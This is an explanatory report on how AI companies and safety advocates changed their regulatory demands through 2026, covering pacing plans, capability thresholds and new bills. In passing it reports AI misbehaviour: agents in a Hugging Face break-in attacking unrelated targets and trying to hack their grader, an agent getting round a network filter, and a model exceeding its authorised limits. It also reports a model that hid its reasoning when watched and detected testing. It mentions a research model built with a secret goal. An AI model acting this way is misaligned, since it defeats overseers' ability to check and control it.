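By 2025 OpenAI wanted much less regulation. In March it asked the White House to shield AI companies from the hundreds of bills before state legislatures, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. The change was probably due to politics and competition, since the new administration disliked AI regulation and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model close to the best American ones. Growing capability can't explain why Altman asked for less, because AI had improved a great deal between his two hearings.

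OpenAI's demands grew again after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In early September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, Axios reported. On 9 September the company called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters. Five days later Altman said that AI progress could go very badly if people lost control of the future to AI, or if power ended up with a single person or company, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

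In *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI memo of 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman add that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding, whereas most arguments for restraint start from the fear that a model will pursue the wrong goals. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as admitting that this was "not a natural position for me".

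OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which the company calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the N words that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that always gives the correct next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score.

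Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. One reason is that models process text in fragments called tokens, and each company divides text differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the natural logarithms of the probabilities they assign to its tokens add up to −2,000 for both. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model's perplexity is e², or about 7.4. If the other divides it into 800, its model's perplexity is e^2.5, or about 12.2. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would solve that problem. A harder problem to fix, which Pachocki also concedes, is that perplexity doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could stay on the permitted side of a perplexity threshold and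 still make its models much more capable, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to use other evaluations as well.

Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen if one didn't. Companies would agree on the standards among themselves, and Altman and Brockman give governments no specific role. OpenAI has not withdrawn its September call for national rules, but its most ambitious idea relies on the weakest means of enforcement.

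### Anthropic before September 2026

In July 2023 Amodei told the Senate that powerful new models should have to pass demanding safety tests, including some by outsiders, before companies could release them. His company, Anthropic, stepped back from that position the next year, when it was ambivalent about California's SB 1047. In 2025 Anthropic mainly wanted disclosure. That June Amodei campaigned publicly against a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, which the Senate dropped by 99 votes to 1. In September Anthropic endorsed California's disclosure law, SB 53. In January 2026 Amodei was still calling transparency laws "the right place to start," SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

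A month later Anthropic weakened its own pledge to pause if safeguards fell behind, which had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. The policy sets out which safeguards the company must have in place as its models become more dangerous. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor. The new version also required the company to publish regular risk reports.

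OpenAI had already made a similar change. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that in 2025 the company added a clause to its safety framework allowing it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Both changes made voluntary commitments less reliable and strengthened the argument for legislation, since two companies had now put in writing that their restraint depended on what their rivals did.

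In June Anthropic began to ask for more. It wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, which Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* treated as a call for a slowdown. On 10 June Amodei went beyond disclosure and asked the government to require tests for four kinds of risk (computer attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research), according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He thought President Trump's executive order on AI should have required these tests. He also worried that Congress was too slow, and his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

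### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei's largest change of mind came between January and September 2026. In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on. On 12 September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The change is smaller than the two quotations suggest, because in January he had also accepted that democracies could build AI somewhat more carefully if export controls held authoritarian states back. His September plan still relies on those controls.

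His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

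Amodei still thinks that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Today's models would give researchers far more to work on during an extra year or two. By this argument, a slowdown becomes more useful as models improve, so rapid progress is one reason he changed his view.

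He proposes three steps:

- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess models during training. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law normally forbids rivals to make such agreements, so they would need a waiver from the government.
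- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Because laws take time, Amodei thought that companies should work together on voluntary standards in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators as well. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concludes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

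### Five principles for a law

By late November Amodei was asking for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a frontier AI law with five elements:

1. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before they trained it or used it internally, as well as before they released it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
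3. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models. Amodei calls this a speed limit, and its purpose is to stop AI from building its own successors without people in the loop.
5. Regulators could block training or use when a model's capabilities passed set thresholds and its safeguards had not kept up.

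This is much stricter than disclosure, and in some respects stricter than the licence Altman proposed in 2023, because it covers models that a company never sells. Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and would leave companies liable for harm even if they had followed the rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) mostly reports the views of critics who think the plan is inadequate, but says it is more detailed and sets more explicit limits than other companies' proposals.

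The power to block a model could be narrow. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's proposals for Congress, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The proposals would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The financial threshold is twice the one in SB 1047. A spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

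A rough calculation shows how much the waiting period could slow a company down. Suppose that it produces a much more capable model every T days and that all its capability research stops for a wait of w days. Its speed falls to

T / (T + w)

of what it was. If T is 150, a 60-day wait cuts the speed to 71% and a 90-day wait to 63%. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own, which would leave 91%. These figures overstate the effect because researchers could go on working with older models. Under the same assumptions, even a 90-day wait would only reduce the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic to about 1.2-fold.

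The table compares the two companies' requests over time. OpenAI's June entry comes from its published policy agenda, in which it put frontier safety first among its priorities (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Agreement or difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Licensing agency, safety standards, audits | Compulsory safety tests before release | Both wanted an outside check before release |
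| 2025 | No approval before release; relief from state laws | Disclosure laws; no federal ban on state laws | Opposed on state laws |
| June 2026 | Policy agenda with frontier safety first | Compulsory tests for four kinds of risk | Anthropic asked for tests beyond the president's order |
| September 2026 | Mandatory national rules; embedded evaluators | Embedded evaluators, agreed limits on pace, talks with China | Agreed on pacing and evaluators |
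| 30 November 2026 | Capability limits agreed among laboratories | A law with waiting periods and power to block training | Both wanted safeguards shown at each threshold; differed on who decides |

Diario TI reports that Amodei welcomed OpenAI's perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure of capability. The two plans of 30 November could therefore fit together, with a law using thresholds that the laboratories had helped to define. But OpenAI's limits would bind companies through an agreement with their competitors, while Anthropic's would be legally binding.

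### Hassabis, Suleyman and Zuckerberg

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes 30 November as a day when the leading laboratories all begged for limits. That overstates what the laboratories other than Amodei's asked for. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. A government could sign such a pact without passing any of Amodei's five rules. Hassabis also said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right".

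Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said in an interview that week that "there is no path forward without regulation". That statement rules out relying on voluntary commitments but leaves open whether he wants disclosure requirements, licensing or something else.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with them in mid-September, implying that the industry did not need a common slowdown, according to ETV Bharat. He cited Meta's own decision to delay a model called Muse over safety and security concerns. He evidently accepts that a company should sometimes hold a model back, but thinks each can decide for itself. A month earlier, he had urged the US government to lower barriers to open models. Developers can't recall open models after release, so his policy would make several of Amodei's rules hard to enforce.

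### Pauses, releases and lobbying

OpenAI paused or shelved work on its models several times in 2026. In August it suspended some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got round a network filter during training. OpenAI says this pause came at a "real competitive cost". The company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

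These pauses followed failures or warning signs in OpenAI's own systems, so they show that the company will stop when something has gone wrong, but pacing would require more than that. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra after testers told the company that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe. Rodriguez reports that the model recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

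Anthropic's main delay moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a shift of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei says the delay was not a response to an accident. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that staff had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Dozens of technical employees have moved to safety and security work, and InfoCom says over 100 more will follow.

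In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical software engineer asks how any outsider would know that the delay happened, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. The company had also already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it had put off training a model by more than a month. The engineer accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But he points out that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first pacing essay and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. By his account, Anthropic gave up more earlier in the year, when it held back Mythos from February to June. Amodei said that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months.

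Both companies therefore accepted some delay and kept selling new frontier models. That is consistent with pacing, but also with token gestures. The public can't see enough of either company's schedule to work out what it gave up by delaying.

OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for independent audits in 2023, but Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, according to Axios. OpenAI could answer, as it did over SB 1047, that such rules should be federal, but Congress has not passed any. Dean Ball of OpenAI also conceded in September that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

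Political donations show a similar division. Brockman was a founding backer of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes candidates who favour strict state AI laws, including Bores. He gave the money personally, not on behalf of OpenAI. Given that donation, his name on the November memo suggests either that he has changed his mind or that he still prefers limits that companies set for themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Meta has set up its own funds for state elections.

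The voluntary White House accord of 29 September fits that second preference. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with Trump to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company retreating from its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. If so, the accord is weak, particularly because two of the six companies have already written exceptions into their own policies.

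### Why no company wants to slow down first

The companies say they continue because each week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI adds that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards.

These are different problems, and an invented example shows why the difference matters. Two companies can each slow down or race. If both slow down, each gains 3, because the technology is safer. If both race, each gains 1. A company that slows down alone gets 0, while its rival gets 2. Let q be the chance that the rival slows down. Slowing down is then the better choice if

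3q > 2q + 1 × (1 − q)

which is true whenever q is above one half. Here each company would slow down if it trusted the other, so embedded evaluators and published figures might be enough. Now suppose that a company racing alone gains 4. Racing is then better by one point whatever the rival does, and inspection changes nothing. Only a penalty for racing would help.

OpenAI's memo suits the case where companies lack trust, and Amodei's proposed law suits the one where they would cheat even with full information. In a more elaborate model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, a larger prize for the winner also makes agreement less likely. Treasury Secretary Bessent describes the largest possible prize when he says that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

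An international agreement would be harder to check than a domestic one. Amodei cites the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, as a model for a speed limit on AI development. The New Indian Express replies that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Evaluators inside American laboratories could tell the difference, but they would need the same access to laboratories in China.

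Amodei also wants to keep China behind in AI by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off its remote access to data centres. This would make it easier for American companies to slow down, but it would also give China less reason to trust an offer of cooperation.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that a large laboratory with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but that the rules do "not work at all for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use. Trump had made the opposite complaint in September, asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The economist George Stigler argued in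 1971 that industries often seek regulation because they expect to benefit from it.

Sacks is right about the arithmetic if the rules apply to everyone. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.04% of the revenue of a company that brings in $50 billion, and half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $40 million.

The start-up would pay nothing under a rule with exemptions like those in California's SB 53, which applies its full duties only to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. The burden would be heaviest for a company just over the threshold, at 4% of revenue, a hundred times the leader's share. With such exemptions, the capture argument no longer applies to small businesses with custom models, but it still applies to a mid-sized company trying to catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI. Amodei's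 principles concern frontier companies, which a bill would have to define. As a drawback of exemptions, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially open ones.

The parts of Amodei's plan would also affect competition in different ways. Tests, audits and embedded evaluators have large fixed costs, so they favour big companies. The waiting period and the capability thresholds would hold back whichever company is ahead, while those behind could keep catching up until they reached the same level. Export controls and stricter measures against distillation (training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers) would protect the leaders from Chinese and low-cost rivals.

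Companies that write rules for themselves usually want those rules to replace state laws and limit their liability. Amodei asks for neither, which is hard to explain as self-interest. Anthropic also asked for compulsory tests in 2023, when it was small and had far less of a market to protect. However, Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to satisfy SB 53 that is separate from the policy it actually uses, which suggests that a large company can meet a reporting duty without changing much.

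OpenAI's memo invites a different suspicion, because competitors who agree to limit how good their products can become would normally be forming a cartel. The limits would also rely on a measure that OpenAI chose and calculates with private code. OpenAI could partly answer this objection by publishing the code or letting an outsider run it.

How the companies bargain over an actual bill would be better evidence of their motives than anything they have published. If Anthropic accepted a law that kept the export controls but dropped the waiting period and the limits on training, Sacks's charge would look much stronger. If it supported a bill that exempted smaller rivals and slowed its own research, the charge would be hard to maintain. The equivalent test for OpenAI is whether it supports a compulsory audit once a national one is on offer. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*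 (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a cool reception outside Anthropic. But Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders want to pass a law, though the White House may resist it.

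## How safety advocates changed their demands

The AI safety movement began as a small network of researchers, donors and non-profits worried about losing control of advanced AI. For most of its history it asked governments for very little, and its members spent their money on technical research and on building good relations with AI laboratories. By late 2026 many members were backing proposals that would let officials shut down a dangerous model. Most of the steps in between can be dated from the movement's own essays and strategy papers.

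### Research and quiet influence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, spent the 2010s studying the mathematics of how a very capable system might reason and keep its goals. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to bring more benefit than the research the grant paid for.

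Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company around safety. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described their view that safety research needs the most advanced models. A model too weak to deceive anyone, for example, is a poor test of whether standard training removes deception. Evan Hubinger was studying this question by building a version of Claude with the secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible.

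In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (August 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander explained why safety advocates rarely campaigned against the laboratories. He compared their situation to a world in which oil companies and environmental campaigners belonged to one friendly "fossil fuel community". Safety researchers had friends at the laboratories who listened to them, and they could have lost that influence by campaigning. A campaign might also have slowed only the most careful companies and let reckless ones, or China, take the lead. These reasons are tactical, so someone who accepted them in 2022 could later support a law without having become more worried.

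### Advocates who wanted rules earlier

Another group of critics sought binding rules years before that, because the harms they studied were already happening. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. That year the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, called on governments to give existing regulators new powers over AI. In May 2019, San Francisco barred its police and other departments from using facial recognition.

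These campaigners also learned early that a disclosure rule can achieve little. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their software, so nobody could tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it.

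For a long time this group distrusted the safety movement. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun says that the left saw safety people as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies. Some of the distrust continued into 2026. In *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, Scorah and Petras (2026) praised Anthropic for warning others about its new model's hacking abilities. But they objected that none of the 12 large technology and finance firms and 40 other organisations it had turned to was a union or civil society group.

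Rapid progress does little to explain why these advocates want regulation, since they already wanted it when AI systems were much weaker.

### Grace's case for considering a slowdown

In December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Katja Grace of AI Impacts published *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Her main claim was that safety researchers should put serious effort into persuading people not to build a dangerous superintelligence, as well as into designing a safe one. They had spent about fifteen years on the hugely ambitious design project, yet many of them dismissed persuasion as unrealistic.

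She answered several objections:

- **A slowdown would hand the race to somebody worse.** Grace replied that this may not be an ordinary arms race. If an unsafe system would kill everyone, including the people who built it, then building the same system first saves nobody.
- **The world can't coordinate.** She listed technologies that people had held back, often without a treaty, including human cloning, genetic engineering of babies, nuclear power and some vaccine research. Several of them would have been valuable to whoever went ahead.
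- **Campaigning would betray friends at the laboratories.** Those friends don't want to die either, so she regarded caution as a form of cooperation with them.
- **It would buy only a few years.** A few years could matter a great deal for research and for politics.

She also pointed out that slowing down need not mean a government ban, since researchers could turn down certain jobs or publish less about how to make models more capable.

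Her historical examples are her most useful evidence, but they aren't conclusive. France kept building nuclear reactors while other countries stopped, and no one ever stood to earn as much from cloning people as companies now expect to earn from AI. Still, the examples refute the claim that humanity never holds back a valuable technology, which is enough to show that the idea was worth considering.

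Grace could have made most of the essay's argument in 2015, because little of it depends on ChatGPT or any other model. Some advocates were therefore rethinking their tactics before GPT-4 came out.

### A pause or conditional commitments

The pause letter of March 2023 turned Grace's question into a public demand. By autumn, safety advocates were arguing over whether to campaign for a pause or for responsible scaling policies, the conditional promises to stop that Christiano backed.

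Hubinger argued for conditional commitments in *RSPs are pauses done right* (October 2023). A campaign for an immediate pause has to convince people who think current models are harmless, and it often leaves unclear what would end the pause. With a conditional commitment, those people only have to agree to stop if a model shows a specific dangerous ability. They give up little if the ability never appears, and legislators get a worked-out standard to copy.

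Holden Karnofsky, who had taken Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board in 2017, also favoured conditional commitments. He wrote that month that if it were up to him the world would pause immediately, but he was unsure whether a partial pause would help. He therefore differed from the pause campaigners more over tactics than over the danger. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president.

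The best argument against such a policy was that it fails if the tests miss the danger, or if the company changes its mind once stopping becomes expensive. Simeon Campos, who runs a French non-profit that rates companies' safety practices, added that the policies never defined how much risk was too much.

Pause campaigners were right about the second of these dangers. By February 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had written exceptions for competition into their policies. But defenders of the commitments, such as Hubinger and Christiano, had never presented them as a substitute for law, and the pause campaign had not achieved a pause either.

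In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (September 2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose raised a different objection to a pause. She argued that chips would keep improving during it, so the first model trained afterwards could be a sudden leap. If the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold each year, the first model after a two-year pause could use 16 times as much as the last one before it. Without the pause, researchers would first have had a year to study a model trained with four times as much.

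The leap is a real drawback, but the larger model would still arrive no earlier than without a pause, and a regulator could make companies restart in stages. It is harder to answer Belrose's other argument, that alignment researchers learn most from working with the newest models and so might make little use of the extra time.

### MIRI turns from research to a halt

MIRI changed its programme more than any other prominent safety group. In late 2020 it told supporters that its main line of research since 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would now prioritise policy and public communication over research. He thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI now sought an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until scientists understood such systems far better.

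A strategy paper that May stated more bluntly that MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. The institute had decided against asking for something milder first and pushing for more later. It reasoned that legislators would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that the danger was extinction.

In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty under which the US and China would lead a ban on training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's laws. GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the treaty would ban training another model on that scale. Owners of even small clusters of advanced chips would have to accept monitoring.

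MIRI's turn from research toward government policy is one of the best-documented changes in the movement, because MIRI explained in writing what it had believed and why it changed course. The turn is poor evidence of growing fear, since MIRI's leaders had expected a catastrophe for years. They changed course because they had lost faith in their research, and because the public's reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made them more hopeful that governments might listen.

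### Disclosure laws after SB 1047

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, advocates who wanted a bill that could pass soon asked for much less. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in 2025, and Newsom signed it that September. It requires companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to report critical incidents within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion.

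In June 2025, New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Companies still have to report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California.

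In both states, a stronger bill became a disclosure law because the governor objected. This suggests that advocates scaled back their demands more because they had to than because they had changed their minds. The timing of their later demands supports this, since many of them asked again for audits and powers to block models when stricter laws began to look possible in 2026.

Some people wanted disclosure for its own sake. In October 2024, a few weeks after the veto of SB 1047, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had supported the bill, and Dean Ball, who had opposed it, jointly proposed transparency rules in *Time*. Fei-Fei Li, who had also opposed the bill, helped lead the expert group whose report became the basis for SB 53. A disclosure law appeals to both sides because people can support it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, and it may produce evidence that changes somebody's mind.

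It also demands less skill from legislators. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (February 2026), Ball listed the lack of safety and security standards among the existing system's weaknesses. He still opposed imposing standards at that point because he doubted policymakers could design them well.

### Bans, caps and a public database

Several proposals that followed the Hugging Face break-in were stricter than SB 1047. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, introduced a similar bill that month, which defines superintelligence as "a system that could disempower state authorities".

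Such a definition describes what people fear, but a regulator could hardly test for it before the system exists. An inspector could check MIRI's limit on computing operations in advance, but the limit would also stop harmless models and would miss a dangerous one trained efficiently enough to stay under it.

Kokotajlo told the journalist Stephen Witt that the law should require every developer to post details of its training runs in a public database, so that academics, auditors and rival companies could watch for trouble in real time. His AI Futures Project also published a detailed scenario in July, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises. The scenario's central proposal is a joint regulatory regime with China, because American officials would otherwise fear that China would carry on while they slowed down.

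Another idea is to limit the share of a company's computing power that it may use for research and development. The company could use the rest to serve customers, so it would lose less money than in a pause. Suppose that its total computing power grows by a factor of g each year, and that a cap cuts the share for research from s₀ to s₁. Its research computing then falls behind by

delay in years = ln(s₀ / s₁) / ln(g)

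If the company's total computing triples every year and the cap cuts the share used for research from 60% to 20%, its research computing falls one year behind where it would have been. It then grows as fast as before unless regulators tighten the cap. Regulators would also have to decide whether an AI agent that answers questions for the company's own engineers counts as research or ordinary use.

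Advocates changed how they campaigned as well as what they asked for. Sun recalls that the more technocratic part of the movement had been unsure whether to talk to Sanders or the right-wing broadcaster Tucker Carlson, and whether a mass movement would do more harm than good. By September, Nate Soares of MIRI had appeared on Carlson's show. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described safety groups as a major source of election money, while the industry-backed fund reported no new donations in the previous quarter. One group that supports AI regulation won all six races it spent money on in November, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*, though several other issues mattered more to voters than AI.

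### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

Revisions to one bill in Congress show how quickly the demands grew. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would have required frontier companies to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, in return, federal rules would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

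By November Trahan was rewriting the bill. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one, and adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, so Trahan may have lost her Republican partner by strengthening the bill.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares that bill with two others from the following weeks. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

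| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control | Power to block, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before each release | Government standards, with power to block release |
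| Automated AI research | Disclosure and audits | – | Limits on the growth of capabilities or of inputs, and required human oversight |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly provides for pacing. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties by acting in ways nobody intended. Its main weakness is that most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

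### California's November report

In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. The order revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting report, which he released on 18 November, goes further than the bill because it would let the state order shutdowns, which SB 1047 left to the companies.

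To issue an emergency order, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, but the company could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

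The report also recommends that California set baseline standards instead of leaving companies to write their own, and that the state have the power to cap recursive self-improvement (summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Companies would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

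One recommendation addresses auditors' dependence on the companies they inspect. In October, Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report suggests that officials could assign auditors instead of letting companies choose their own.

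Alondra Nelson, one of the four experts who advised on the report, had led work on the Biden administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2022 document about discrimination, privacy and other present harms. Her role suggests the two groups of advocates can now support some of the same rules, even if they want them for different reasons.

None of the proposals is binding. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to start work on the proposals with the legislature in January, and that safety advocates welcomed the plan. An ordinary California law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, but an urgent one can take effect at once if two thirds of legislators vote for it.

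### Whether legislation is too slow

Just as these bills appeared, some safety advocates gave up on legislation. METR's report on Anthropic had convinced them that recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* warns that a plan is no good if it needs more time than that, but also rejects any plan that would fail if the crisis came after 2027.

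Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that President Trump opposes binding AI rules and that overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, argue that it is too early to give up on legislation. They note that Congress can move fast when it wants to, and think that states may move faster. They also quote the journalist Kelsey Piper, who argues that if legislation were hopeless, advocates could only try to persuade the companies to slow down voluntarily, which she considers a terrible plan. Wiblin adds that Congress could start with measures that both parties already like, such as protecting model weights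 from Chinese theft, and attach others to must-pass bills.

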